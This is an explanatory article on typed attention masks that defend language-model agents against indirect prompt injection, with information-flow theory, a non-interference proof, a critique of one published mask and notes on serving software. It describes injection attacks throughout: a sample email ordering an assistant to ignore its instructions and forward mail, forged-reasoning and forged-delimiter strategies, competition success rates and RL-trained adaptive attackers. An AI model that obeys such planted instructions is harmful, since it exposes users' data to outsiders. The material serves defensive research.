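# Typed attention masks in transformers: which flows of information they can block, and what depends on correct token labels

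## How text influences text inside a transformer

A typed attention mask is a rule inside a language model that determines which parts of the input may influence the processing of which other parts, based on where each part came from. Chatbots and AI agents receive their input as one long sequence containing the developer's instructions, the user's request, and any emails, web pages or files the task involves. A typed mask requires each item in this sequence to have a label, called its channel, that identifies its source and how far that source should be trusted. The mask then prevents items in some channels from taking information from items in others. Its main use is defensive. Language models sometimes follow instructions contained in text written by strangers, and keeping that text away from privileged parts of the computation would block some of the ways this happens.

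### An email with an order in it

Take an assistant that manages a mailbox. Its input holds five stretches of text, in this order:

- S, the system prompt, in which the developer tells the model to look after the mailbox and to act only on its owner's requests;
- U, the owner's request for a summary of the day's mail about a building project;
- W, an email from outside the company, which reports that the windows will arrive on 12 May and, further down, orders the reader to ignore earlier instructions and forward the newest message in the mailbox to an address the sender controls;
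- U2, a follow-up from the owner, who asks when the windows will arrive;
- G, the tokens that the model generates in reply.

A good G gives the date, while a bad G contains a call to the tool that sends mail. The example leaves out the model's earlier replies and its requests to fetch mail, which a real conversation would also contain. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) starts from nearly the same scenario.

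The order inside W is a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker places in a model's input and that the model follows as if it were an authorised instruction. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types text meant to override S. In an indirect injection, as here, the attacker leaves the text where the model will fetch it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) credits the distinction to Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023). Indirect injection is awkward to handle because the owner wants the date, so nobody can simply discard W. The model should read and analyse W without following instructions in it, an aim that researchers call instruction-data separation.

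### Tokens, states and attention

Software first cuts the text into tokens, each a common word or a fragment of one. The model looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Each position in the sequence then has its own state, a vector that starts as the embedding and that every layer adds to. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into a probability for each possible next token. The serving software picks one and appends it to the sequence, and the model runs again for the new position. This process produces G one token at a time.

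Attention is the step at which a position takes in material from other positions. The model multiplies the state at each position by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, one attention step is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

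where $d$ is the length of a query or key vector. It is easier to follow for a single position $i$. The model computes a score $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$ against every position $j$, which is large when the query at $i$ and the key at $j$ point in similar directions. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, $a_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_m e^{s_{im}}$. The output at $i$ is the weighted average of the values, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. In this step $i$ is the query position, the one that reads, and $j$ is a key position, one that it reads. "Reading" means no more than this weighted average.

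Each layer runs many such steps in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices. Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B has 64 heads in each of its 80 layers, or 5,120 in all. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier interpretability work that found heads specialise: some copy text from earlier in the input, some suppress copying, and some matter for following instructions. It also cites findings that, under a prompt injection, particular heads shift their weight from the legitimate instruction to the injected one. The attack therefore shows up in the quantities $a_{ij}$, which is one reason to intervene there.

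A stronger reason is that there is nowhere else to intervene, at least between positions. Leaving out normalisation for a moment, a typical layer updates the state $x_i$ in two moves:

$$y_i = x_i + \sum_h O_h \sum_j a^{(h)}_{ij} v^{(h)}_j, \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = y_i + F(y_i).$$

Here $h$ runs over the heads, $O_h$ is a learned matrix that brings a head's output back to the size of the state, and $F$ is the feed-forward network, a block of further learned arithmetic. The index $j$, which stands for the other positions, appears only in the attention sum. $F$ takes only $y_i$ as input, and normalisation rescales a state using only that state's own statistics, so neither brings in information from other positions. *What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026) uses the premise that attention is the only route between positions to prove that a mask can isolate a marked stretch of text completely.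 The premise holds for pure transformers, but some newer models also have recurrent layers, which pass a running state from each position to the next, and a mask on attention does not block that route.

Information can also travel indirectly, across several layers. Suppose that U2 reads W in the first layer, so that the state at U2 depends on W. In the second layer, a position in G can read U2 and pick up some of what came from W, even if it never reads W itself. With 80 layers, information can pass through many intermediate positions. Any rule about which positions may read which others must account for these indirect routes as well as the direct one.

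### Masks, the cache and the order of the text

To forbid a read, the model adds a number to the score before the softmax:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V,$$

with $M_{ij} = 0$ where position $i$ may read position $j$ and $M_{ij} = -\infty$ where it may not. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, the forbidden position gets a weight of exactly zero, and the softmax divides its share among the rest.

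In an invented example, a position in U2 has attention scores of 1, 2 and 3 for one token each from S, U and W, ignoring all other tokens. The weights are then 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. A hard mask adds minus infinity to W's score, which changes the weights to 0.27, 0.73 and 0, so the result no longer depends on W's key or value. A soft gate, or attention bias, instead adds a finite amount, usually learned, that raises or lowers a channel's weight without fixing it at zero. Subtracting 3 from W's score, for example, leaves W with a weight of 0.09. That weight may well be harmless, but information can still flow from W, and a different W token could score 8 and dominate even after the subtraction.

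Every language model of the usual generating kind already uses one hard mask. The causal mask forbids a position to read anything that comes after it. Applied to the example, it allows these reads:

| Query position in | S | U | W | U2 | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | yes | no | no | no | no |
| U | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| W | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| U2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
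| G | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

(Within a stretch, each token reads itself and the tokens before it.) The column for W shows which stretches the outsider's email can influence. Whatever it contains, the email cannot affect S and U, which come before it, but it can affect U2 and G. A typed mask keeps the causal mask and changes some of the remaining "yes" entries to "no" based on the channels. The natural candidate is the entry that lets U2 read W, because it allows the outsider's email to influence how the model processes the owner's own words.

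Because of the causal mask, the keys and values at earlier positions stay the same as later tokens arrive, so serving software computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache. When the model starts on G, it uses the stored keys and values for S, U, W and U2 in every layer. Deleting W's entries from the cache at that point would be too late to undo W's influence, because U2's entries were computed when U2 could attend to W and may already contain information from it.

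### Roles are tokens too

The attention formula has no term for who wrote a token. Costa and colleagues describe a conversation as a list of messages, each with the role of system, user, assistant or tool, which the software then serialises into a single string for the model. It does this with a chat template, which puts special marker tokens around each message to show where it begins and whose it is. The markers have embeddings and keys, and attention heads read them like any other token. Shilov and colleagues give the markers their own channel, partly because the template includes the token that opens the sequence. That token usually acts as an attention sink, where a head can put weight it doesn't need elsewhere, since its weights must sum to one.

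When a model treats U as a request and W as material, it is because training taught it to respond to the markers and the wording. Tokens in W and S are scored in the same way, by the product of query and key. Attackers exploit this by writing text that resembles a different part of the input. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks in a large competition into 27 strategies. The one with the highest success rate was a forged chain of thought, in which the injected text poses as the model's own reasoning. Forged delimiters and forged user or assistant messages were among the three strategies that transferred best from one model to another. In the example, an attack in W works well when it passes for G or U2. A channel label that the software keeps outside the text is meant to identify the text's origin in a way the wording can't change, but it helps only if the software assigns it correctly.

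### How often injection still worked in 2026

Training has made models much harder to fool, but none tested so far is immune. In a competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to get 13 leading models of late 2025 to do what an attacker wanted. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

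Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for. A real sender of W would have to guess. But the rates also leave out some harmful actions, because nearly all scenarios counted an attack only if the model's final reply hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts, and its final reply revealed the action in about half of those runs. An attack that is revealed afterward can still harm the user, for example by sending their mail to a stranger.

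The number of successful attacks also kept growing in step with the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Robustness varied by task. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios, while attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 succeeded at least once in every scenario on which those models were tested. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, which suggests that instruction-following models share a weakness rather than having separate bugs.

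Injections can still succeed against newer models. Shilov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to rewrite an attacker's goal into an injection tuned to a particular target. Against GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model of 2026, the trained attacker succeeded in 36% of cases, while the fixed attacks of a standard benchmark never succeeded. An attack designed or optimised against the defence under test is called an adaptive attack, and this gap in success rates is the reason to distrust any defence tested only against a fixed list of attacks. Gray Swan's competition is now a recurring event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a newer language model, lists rounds in April, June, July and August 2026.

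Dziemian and colleagues conclude that better training alone is not enough, and call for architectures that separate untrusted input from decisions about what to do. Computer security researchers developed theory for this kind of requirement decades before language models existed.

### Rules about where information may flow

Information-flow control is the study of where data may end up. In 1976 most protection mechanisms controlled only whether a given program could open a given file. Denning (1976) pointed out in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* that such mechanisms ignore the paths that a set of permissions creates when programs pass data along. The relay from W through U2 to G presents the same problem.

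The exact statement of what it means for no information to flow came from Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*. They model a system as a machine that takes a sequence $w$ of commands from various users and shows each user some output. Let $\mathrm{purge}_A(w)$ be the same sequence with every command from group $A$ struck out. Group $A$ does not interfere with group $B$ if, for every possible sequence $w$ and every user $u$ in $B$,

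$$\mathrm{output}(w, u) = \mathrm{output}(\mathrm{purge}_A(w), u).$$

Whatever $A$ does, $B$ sees what it would have seen had $A$ done nothing.

In the mailbox example, the outsider corresponds to $A$, and the protected states, such as those at S, U and U2, correspond to $B$'s output. Non-interference then requires these states to be the same whatever W contains. Deleting W would shift the positions of all later tokens, so Russinovich's version compares the original with substitute text of equal length. Unlike an attack success rate, which covers only the attacks that somebody tried, non-interference covers every possible W, including those that no attacker has thought of yet. However, it applies only to the protected states, so if G reads W, the property gives no assurance about G.

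Denning introduced a way to handle many labels at once. Each piece of data belongs to a class, and a relation $A \to B$ states that information in class $A$ may flow into class $B$. When a computation combines data from two classes, the result belongs to their least upper bound, written $A \oplus B$, which is the lowest class into which both may flow. A sum computed from a public number and a secret one is secret. In a system that holds medical and financial records, a document that draws on both belongs to the class "medical and financial" and may flow only where both kinds may. Under mild assumptions, the classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound.

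The ordering has to be transitive. Denning argues that a program that copies $a$ to $b$ and then $b$ to $c$ has in effect copied $a$ to $c$, so a policy that permits both steps but forbids the combined flow contradicts itself. Goguen and Meseguer did not require transitivity, so that they could cover policies under which information may pass from one party to another only through an approved intermediary. A transformer has no such intermediary by default. A position in U2 that has read W passes on whatever its state holds, so Denning's assumption is safer for masks.

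Denning also distinguished explicit flows from implicit ones. The instruction "if $a = 0$ then set $b$ to 0" doesn't copy $a$ anywhere, but anyone who knows that $b$ was not 0 beforehand can learn whether $a$ was 0 by checking $b$ afterwards. An injection can work the same way. If W causes the model to forward a message, the outsider has influenced the model's choice of action, even if the message contains no words from W.

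Two rules from the same period apply the general theory to reading and writing. The Bell-LaPadula rule protects confidentiality. METU's course text *Data Protection and Security* gives its two halves: nobody may read data above their own clearance level or write to a level below it. Denning shows why these are enough for a mechanism of this form. A process at level $p$ reads $a$ only if $a \to p$ and writes $b$ only if $p \to b$, so any flow from $a$ to $b$ satisfies $a \to b$. The Biba rule, which Kenneth Biba developed at the research organisation MITRE in the 1970s, reverses these restrictions to protect data against corruption (integrity). A program may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself and modify only data no more trustworthy than itself, so less trustworthy data cannot corrupt more trustworthy data, even through a chain of non-malicious programs.

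These rules are simpler to apply to attention because each position reads from others but updates only its own state. A mask therefore needs only the reading half of each rule. Under the integrity rule, trusted positions may not read untrusted ones, which stops U2 from reading W. Under the confidentiality rule, positions with low clearance may not read secret ones. If S contained salary figures and the reply were going to someone not entitled to see them, G could not read those figures. Costa and colleagues apply both kinds of label outside the model, to whole messages and tool calls. In their mailbox scenario, the system refuses to send mail to an external address whenever the model's input contains an untrusted email. A typed mask applies the same idea inside the model, at each attention step.

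Biba also considered a more lenient policy, the low-water mark. It lets a program read anything, but the program's trust level then drops to that of the least trusted data it has read. He found the results disagreeable in practice. A program could lose the right to modify things it needed by reading the wrong file, and could regain that right only by starting again. The assistant has a similar problem. It has to let G read W to tell its owner about 12 May, and under the low-water mark everything it writes from then on counts as no more trustworthy than the outsider's email.

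## The hard mask: the rule, the proof and its direction

The integrity rule becomes a mask once every token has a trust level. Write $T_i$ for the level at position $i$, with a higher number for a more trusted source. A query position may read a key position only if the key's trust is at least as high as its own. Together with the causal mask, this fixes the amount that the model adds to each attention score:

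$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \le i \text{ and } T_j \ge T_i, \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the mailbox example, S has level 100, U and U2 have level 80, and W has level 20. The level of G is a design choice. Shilov and colleagues treat the model's own output as trusted, like the system and user prompts. A more cautious designer would give G the same level as W, since a reply that draws on the outsider's email may contain whatever the outsider put there. The table covers both choices. A dash marks a read that the causal mask forbids, and "blocked" marks a read that only the trust rule forbids.

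| Query position in | S (100) | U (80) | W (20) | U2 (80) | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | yes | – | – | – | – |
| U | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| W | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| U2 | yes | yes | blocked | yes | – |
| G, if trusted (80) | yes | yes | blocked | yes | yes |
| G, if labelled as W (20) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

(G here includes the marker that opens the reply, because the model picks the reply's first token from the state at that position.)

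If G is trusted, nothing in W can affect the reply. The order to forward mail has no effect, but the reply also cannot include the 12 May date from W. If G has W's level, the reply can include the date, but the order can also affect it. In both cases, the outsider cannot influence the owner's follow-up, U2.

The rule adds very little to the causal mask, because it blocks a read only where a more trusted position comes after a less trusted one. If trust never rises through the input, the rule blocks nothing, and the model computes exactly what it would without the rule.

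A ranking can also put G too high. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) ranks the assistant's own tokens below the developer's instructions but above the user's input, with external content last. Under the hard rule, a G with that rank could read only S and itself, so the owner's question would never reach it. The paper's design avoids this because it uses learned, finite amounts instead of minus infinity and strongly suppresses only the assistant's reading of external content.

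### The proof

The guarantee covers changes to the untrusted text. For a given level $t$, a position is protected if its trust is at least $t$. With $t = 80$ and G at W's level, the protected positions are those in S, U and U2. Suppose the model runs on two inputs that have the same length, the same labels and the same tokens at every protected position, while the other tokens may differ in any way. The claim is that after every layer, each protected position has the same state in both runs.

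The proof is by induction over the layers. Before the first layer, the state at a position is its embedding, which depends only on the token there and perhaps on the position number. Protected positions hold the same tokens in both runs, so they start with the same states.

Now suppose that the protected states agree after some layer, and take a protected position $q$ in the next one.

1. The model computes the query at $q$ from the state at $q$, so the query is the same in both runs.
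2. The mask lets $q$ read position $j$ only if $T_j \ge T_q$. Since $T_q \ge t$, it follows that $T_j \ge t$, so $j$ is protected too. Its state agrees in the two runs, and therefore so do its key and its value.
3. The keys at unprotected positions may differ, but the mask adds minus infinity to their scores. They contribute $e^{-\infty} = 0$ to the softmax, both as weights of their own and in the sum by which the softmax divides. The weights at $q$ are therefore the same in both runs, and so is the weighted average of the values.
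4. Normalisation and the feed-forward network use only the state at $q$, so they bring in no difference.

So the state at $q$ also agrees after this layer, and the same argument applies to each later layer. Russinovich uses the same induction for his exact span veto, whose only two classes are a marked stretch of text and everything outside it that is not allowed to read it.

If G is also protected, a second induction extends the result to the whole reply. The two runs give the same probabilities for the first token, so the software picks the same token in both if it makes the same random choice. That token is then added to both inputs as another identical protected token. The same argument applies to each later token, so the outsider cannot change any part of the reply.

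The third step depends on the mask acting before the softmax. In the earlier invented example, a position in U2 had scores of 1, 2 and 3 for tokens from S, U and W, which gave weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Suppose the software set W's weight to zero only after the softmax. S and U would keep their weights of 0.09 and 0.24. If the outsider then found a token with a score of 8 instead of 3, those weights would fall to about 0.001 and 0.002. W's value would not reach U2, but the outsider could still make the developer's instructions count for almost nothing by increasing the sum in the softmax's denominator. Adding minus infinity to W's score before the softmax removes W from that sum.

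### Every layer, every head, and a transitive order

One unmasked layer is enough to break the guarantee. In an 80-layer model with the mask missing only from layer 10, U2 reads W in that layer. From layer 11 onward, the keys and values at U2 carry material from the email, and every later position with access to U2 can pick it up. The masks in layers 11 to 80 don't block this because they depend on labels, and U2 is still labeled as a trusted message. A gap in the last layer is less serious for U2, because no other position reads its state after that point, but it is just as serious for a trusted G, which would read W immediately before the model chooses the next token.

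The mask must also cover every head. A layer adds the outputs of all its heads into a single state, so anything that one head brings in is available to every head in the next layer. In Llama-3.3-70B, a mask on 5,119 of the 5,120 heads would still leave a route from W to U2. As a statistical defence, a mask on most heads might well stop most attacks, but it can't guarantee that no information flows from W to U2.

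Transitivity enters in the second step of the proof, where $T_j \ge T_q$ and $T_q \ge t$ together give $T_j \ge t$. Numerical levels always have this property, whereas a hand-written list of permissions may not. Suppose the mailbox assistant also receives calendar entries, C, placed between W and U2, and an administrator writes three rules:

- calendar entries may read email, because many entries come from invitations;
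- the owner's messages may read calendar entries;
- the owner's messages may not read email.

C attends to W in the first layer, and U2 attends to C in the second. Each attention step satisfies all three rules, but the email still influences U2. Denning's objection to a policy that permits two steps but forbids their combination applies directly here.

The induction requires a protected set that is closed under reading, meaning that protected positions may read only protected positions. Under the administrator's rules, the smallest such set that contains U2 also contains C, and therefore W, so we cannot conclude anything about U2 from the induction.

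With numerical levels, the mask doesn't block information flow between tokens at the same level. If two emails both have level 20, the instruction hidden in the earlier one can change how the model processes the later one. To prevent this between senders, a designer could give each outside sender a separate label and let their emails read S and U but not other senders' emails. The levels are then only partially ordered, and the proof still holds.

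### Contextual Integrity Verification

Gupta (2025), in *Can AI Keep a Secret?*, proposed a trust mask for existing models called Contextual Integrity Verification (CIV). It works on frozen weights, so it needs no retraining. Its five trust levels, from highest to lowest, are system prompt, user, tools, documents and web. The values of 100, 80 and 20 used above for S, U and W come from Gupta's examples.

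Each token carries its trust level and a signature. The server computes the signature from the token, its level and its position using HMAC-SHA-256, a standard method for making codes that nobody can forge without the secret key. If a token and its signature no longer match, the server aborts the request. The signature shows only that the server assigned the level, so a token with the wrong level also gets a valid signature. The level and signature take 33 bytes per token, or about 0.13 megabytes for an input of 4,096 tokens.

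A generated token inherits the lowest trust level among the tokens the model has processed so far. This rule applies Biba's low-water mark to text and gives the reply to the mailbox owner level 20. The software stores the levels in the key-value cache, so the mask still works when the model attends to earlier text.

CIV also has an optional part that Gupta calls a robustness gate. It multiplies each update to the state at position $i$ by

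$$g_i = 0.8^{\,n_i},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of tokens with higher trust than $i$, and it keeps the result between 0.01 and 1. In Gupta's worked example, a user token after one system segment gets a factor of 0.8. That counts segments, although the formula counts tokens. Taken literally, the formula would push every user token to the floor of 0.01 after a system prompt of just 21 tokens, and the model could hardly process the user's request at all. Gupta's tests of normal use suggest that the software counted segments or did something else.

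Gupta tested CIV on Llama-3-8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, using two sets of attacks. Elite-Attack has 100 hand-checked prompts from ten families, and SoK-246 has 246 prompts from a survey of guardrails. Gupta compared CIV with three tools that look for attacks in the text itself. False positives are harmless inputs that a defence treats as attacks. Similarity is the share of output tokens that exactly match the undefended model's output.

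| Defence | ASR, Elite-Attack | ASR, SoK-246 | False positives | Similarity | Added latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 48% | 0% | 100% | – |
| LLM-Guard | 28% | 25% | 11% | 96% | 18% |
| PromptArmor | 23% | 21% | 13% | 95% | 22% |
| Rebuff | 16% | 17% | 63% | 90% | 780% |
| CIV | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93.1% | 109% |

An answer took about 9.2 seconds with CIV and 4.4 seconds without it. Gupta attributes the difference to unoptimised data handling, which is plausible because a fixed mask adds little arithmetic to attention.

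The figures for normal use come from a benchmark of only ten tasks, including mathematics, translation and coding. Even if CIV's actual false-positive rate were 25%, it would get through ten independent tasks without a false positive about one time in eighteen. The rates of 11%, 13% and 63% for the other tools cannot come from running ten tasks once each, so Gupta must have repeated the tasks or used other inputs for those tools.

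The similarity of 93.1% is also hard to interpret. Gupta notes that random sampling makes the same model's outputs vary on the same prompt, but reports no comparison between two runs of the undefended model. The 6.9% difference could come from the mask, from sampling, or from both. CIV also changed perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text, by less than 0.01%. Any trust mask would give this result if the test text had a single label throughout, because no trust mask blocks attention between tokens of equal trust.

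### A mask that points the other way

The mask that Gupta prints does not match the integrity rule. In the notation used here, it reads

$$M_{ij} = -\infty \ \text{ where } T_j > T_i, \qquad M_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ everywhere else.}$$

A position may read only what is at most as trusted as itself. This is the confidentiality rule, with trust in the role of clearance. Gupta's theorem, by contrast, is about integrity. It states that if position $p$ has lower trust than position $q$, then the final state at $q$ does not depend on the token at $p$:

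$$T_p < T_q \;\Rightarrow\; \frac{\partial H_q^{(N)}}{\partial e_p} = 0,$$

where $e_p$ is the embedding at $p$ and $H_q^{(N)}$ is the state at $q$ after all $N$ layers.

To test this, let $p$ be a WEB token with trust 20 and $q$ a later SYSTEM token with trust 100, such as one from a reminder that a developer's software adds after each fetched page. Here $q$ is the query and $p$ is the key, so $T_i = 100$ and $T_j = 20$. The mask as printed adds 0 to the attention score, so $q$ can attend to $p$.

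Suppose the SYSTEM token scores 2 against the WEB token and 1 against itself, which gives attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Let values be single numbers, 1 for the SYSTEM token and $v$ for the WEB token. The attention output at the SYSTEM position is then $0.27 + 0.73v$, which is 0.27 if $v = 0$ and 7.6 if $v = 10$. According to the theorem, the output should not depend on $v$. With the inequality reversed, the SYSTEM token attends only to itself and the output is 1, whatever the page contains.

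The theorem does hold if the SYSTEM token comes before the WEB token, because the causal mask stops the SYSTEM token from reading anything later, as it does in an unmodified model. CIV's only addition is to stop the WEB token from reading the SYSTEM token, which doesn't protect the developer's instructions from the page.

Gupta's proof gets the direction of attention wrong. He correctly observes that the mask sets $\alpha_{pq}$, the weight with which $p$ reads $q$, to zero. He then concludes that nothing flows from the key and value at $p$ to $q$, but that would require $\alpha_{qp} = 0$. In the next line he restricts the reads of $q$ to keys with $T_j \ge T_q$, although the printed mask allows exactly those with $T_j \le T_q$. If the inequality in the mask is reversed, the remaining steps are sound and amount to the induction above.

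A single misprinted sign does not explain the mismatch, because the second version of the paper gives the mask twice as a formula and once in a diagram, all in the same direction. The surrounding text also states that a token may not attend to one with strictly higher trust. The robustness gate exists to compensate for higher-trust tokens that a position cannot reach, but under the integrity rule the only higher-trust tokens it cannot reach are later ones.

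Applied to the mailbox, with G at level 20 by inheritance, the printed mask gives these flows:

| Query position in | S (100) | U (80) | W (20) | U2 (80) | G (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | yes | – | – | – | – |
| U | blocked | yes | – | – | – |
| W | blocked | blocked | yes | – | – |
| U2 | blocked | yes | yes | yes | – |
| G | blocked | blocked | yes | blocked | yes |

U2 attends to the outsider's email. G attends only to that email and its own earlier tokens, not to the developer's instructions or the owner's question. If the mask held in every layer, the outsider would be the only party whose text could directly influence the reply.

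Gupta may have wanted both directions at once, since his listed goals include integrity and confidentiality. A single number per token can't usefully enforce both. Integrity requires $T_j \ge T_i$ and confidentiality requires $T_j \le T_i$, so under both rules a position could read only tokens at its own level. U could not read S, so the system prompt could not influence how the model handles the owner's request. Costa and colleagues avoid this problem by giving data separate labels for integrity and confidentiality.

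Gupta also may not have masked every layer of the model. He reports patching "its 20 decoder layers", but Llama-3-8B has 32. If 20 is accurate, the other 12 layers used only the causal mask, which lets any position read any earlier one. The theorem would then fail for the tested model even with the direction of the inequality corrected.

### What the 0% can show

The printed formulas do not show which mask the tested software applied. This matters little, because neither direction explains why every attack failed.

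Gupta illustrates the threat in the integrity direction with two attacks. In one, a user asks the model to reveal a secret system prompt. In the other, the user asks about a bill in parliament, and the web page that the model fetches contains an invisible instruction to end the answer with a false notice of administrator access. The sources appear in the order system, user, reply in the first attack and system, user, web, reply in the second. Trust never rises in either sequence, because the reply inherits the lowest level present. The corrected mask therefore blocks nothing that the causal mask does not already block. The patched model would compute the same outputs as the undefended model, and attacks of these two types would succeed as often as before. The robustness gate could still change the outputs, but Gupta also measured 0% with the gate switched off.

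The printed direction works better against the user who wants the system prompt. With the mask in every layer, reply tokens could not attend to the system prompt, so the model could not repeat it. The model could not follow the prompt either, so it would not be able to tell a user that its developer had named it Alex. This direction gives no protection against the invisible text on the web page, because reply tokens can attend to that text. It also doesn't help against DAN prompts, another family in Elite-Attack, in which the user asks the model to play a character who ignores all rules. These prompts arrive in the user channel, which has the same level as the reply, so reply tokens can attend to them too.

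Something other than non-interference must therefore account for at least part of the result. In describing the metrics, Gupta does not state how an attack was judged successful, and a strict criterion could have counted partial successes as failures. Requests that the server aborted could also have counted as failures, and the results table has no column for them. The patch could also have disturbed the model enough to make the attacks fail. The similarity figure is evidence against severe damage, but it covers only ten tasks that depend little on a system prompt and, as far as their description shows, need no web page.

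Gupta also removed or changed parts of CIV one at a time. False positives stayed at 0% in every variant.

| Variant | ASR | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Full CIV | 0% | 93.1% |
| Hard mask without the robustness gate | 0% | 94.0% |
| Soft mask (setting 12) | 1.2% | 95.0% |
| No inheritance of trust by generated tokens | 3.2% | 93.5% |
| Labels without signatures | 7.1% | 93.0% |
| No trust levels in the cache, 8,000-token context | 9.4% | 92.8% |

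Some of these results fit the theory, since a mask that loses its labels in a long context should let attacks through, and a finite penalty should be weaker than an infinite one. If the setting of 12 is the amount the soft mask subtracts from a forbidden score, the mask divides the unnormalised weight by about 160,000. Even so, 1.2% of attacks got through. The gate, which Gupta says improves task performance, made the output slightly less similar to the original.

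The row for unsigned labels is harder to explain. The attacks in both suites are prompts, and the software stores the labels outside the text, where a prompt can't alter them. Removing the signatures should therefore leave the labels and the attack success rate unchanged. The 7.1% rate also doesn't correspond to a whole number of attacks out of 100, 246 or the combined 346, so it must be some kind of average, but the table doesn't specify which kind. These rates can't show that each component contributes what the theory predicts.

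At 95% confidence, 0 successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 3%, and 0 in 246 with a rate of up to 1.2%. These limits apply only to further prompts of the same kind. Both suites are fixed lists, and even an undefended model can show a 0% attack success rate on a fixed list. Shilov and colleagues measured 0% with fixed attacks against the undefended GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but 97% with their strongest trained attacker.

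A direct test of the theorem would put a trusted message after an untrusted one, swap the untrusted text for other text of the same length, and compare the trusted message's states in every layer. The printed CIV mask would fail this test at the first layer where the trusted message's tokens attend to the untrusted ones. Russinovich ran a test of this kind on his own mask, comparing every number bit for bit. He notes that CIV has no such bit-level guarantee and that the tokens it generates still attend to untrusted input.

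## What the software must do for the guarantee to hold

The induction proof applies to an idealised model. A deployed model runs on software that reuses stored results, processes many users' requests together and rounds every number, and any of these can break the guarantee. Of the hard masks described so far, Russinovich's exact span veto has had the most thorough checks on real serving software.

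To apply the veto, someone marks a stretch of text, the span $R$, and in every layer and head the software adds

$$M_{ij} = -\infty \ \text{ where } i \notin R \text{ and } j \in R$$

to the causal mask. Positions outside the span cannot read inside it. Positions inside the span can still read one another and the text before them, and positions outside can still read each other. In the mailbox example, marking W stops U2 and G from reading the outsider's email, just as the trust mask does when G is trusted.

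### The proposition and its tests

Take two inputs $x$ and $x'$ with the same tokens outside the span. The spans start at the same position and have the same number of tokens, but their content may differ in any way. Write $a_i^{(\ell)}(x)$ for the state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. Russinovich's proposition is that

$$a_i^{(\ell)}(x) = a_i^{(\ell)}(x') \quad \text{for every layer } \ell \text{ and every } i \notin R,$$

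provided that two conditions hold:

1. In every layer, the software blocks every route by which information could pass from the span to positions outside it.
2. The software is deterministic and batch-invariant, which means that a request produces the same numbers every time, whatever other requests the server is handling.

The first condition makes the states mathematically equal, and the second also makes them identical in every bit, which matters mainly for testing. A tester can then treat any differing bit as a failure. If the numbers vary for harmless reasons, the tester has to choose a tolerance and could miss a leak whose effect is smaller than that tolerance.

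Russinovich runs four tests on each model, using the software that would actually serve it:

- **Substitution.** The tester replaces the span's content with other text of the same length. Every state outside the span must stay the same, bit for bit.
- **Attention weight.** The total weight that outside positions give to the span must be exactly zero.
- **Unmarked text.** On a document with no marked span, the model must compute exactly what it computes without the veto.
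- **Hidden facts.** The tester puts facts only inside the span and asks about them. Without the veto, the model recovered 8 of 8. With it, the model recovered 0 of 8 and answered that it did not know.

All ten adapted models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 120 billion parameters, passed. Six needed more than an attention mask.

| Models | What the veto requires |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-4-31B, OLMo-32B, MiniCPM3-4B | Mask on attention |
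| Qwen3.5-4B, Falcon-H1-0.5B, recurrentgemma-2B, granite-4.0-h-micro | Mask, plus a second computation of the recurrent state |
| Qwen3-Coder-80B | Mask, second computation, and a per-token certification of the expert layers |
| gpt-oss-120B | Mask, with every expert computed for every token |

The substitution test is the strongest of the four because it can detect a leak by any route. The hidden-facts test is much weaker, since a model that could still recover 30% of hidden facts would miss all eight about one time in seventeen. A model can also fail to answer for reasons other than a blocked route. Russinovich trained models to imitate the veto, which reduced their dependence on the hidden text but did not remove it. He advises against using such a model as a quarantine.

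### A cache from before the mask

Serving software often reuses the key-value cache across requests. If a hundred employees ask about the same contract, the server can process the contract once and start every request from the stored keys and values.

Suppose one clause of the contract is for the legal department only, and the first request comes from a lawyer. The server computes the cache with the clause visible, so the entries for all later paragraphs may contain information from it. When someone in sales then sends a request, the server masks the clause, but every position in the new request can still read those later entries. Russinovich warns that applying per-user masks to a shared cache silently voids the guarantee. Checking the new request's attention weights would not reveal the problem, because the weight on the clause would be zero. To catch it, the tester has to run the substitution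 test with the cache included.

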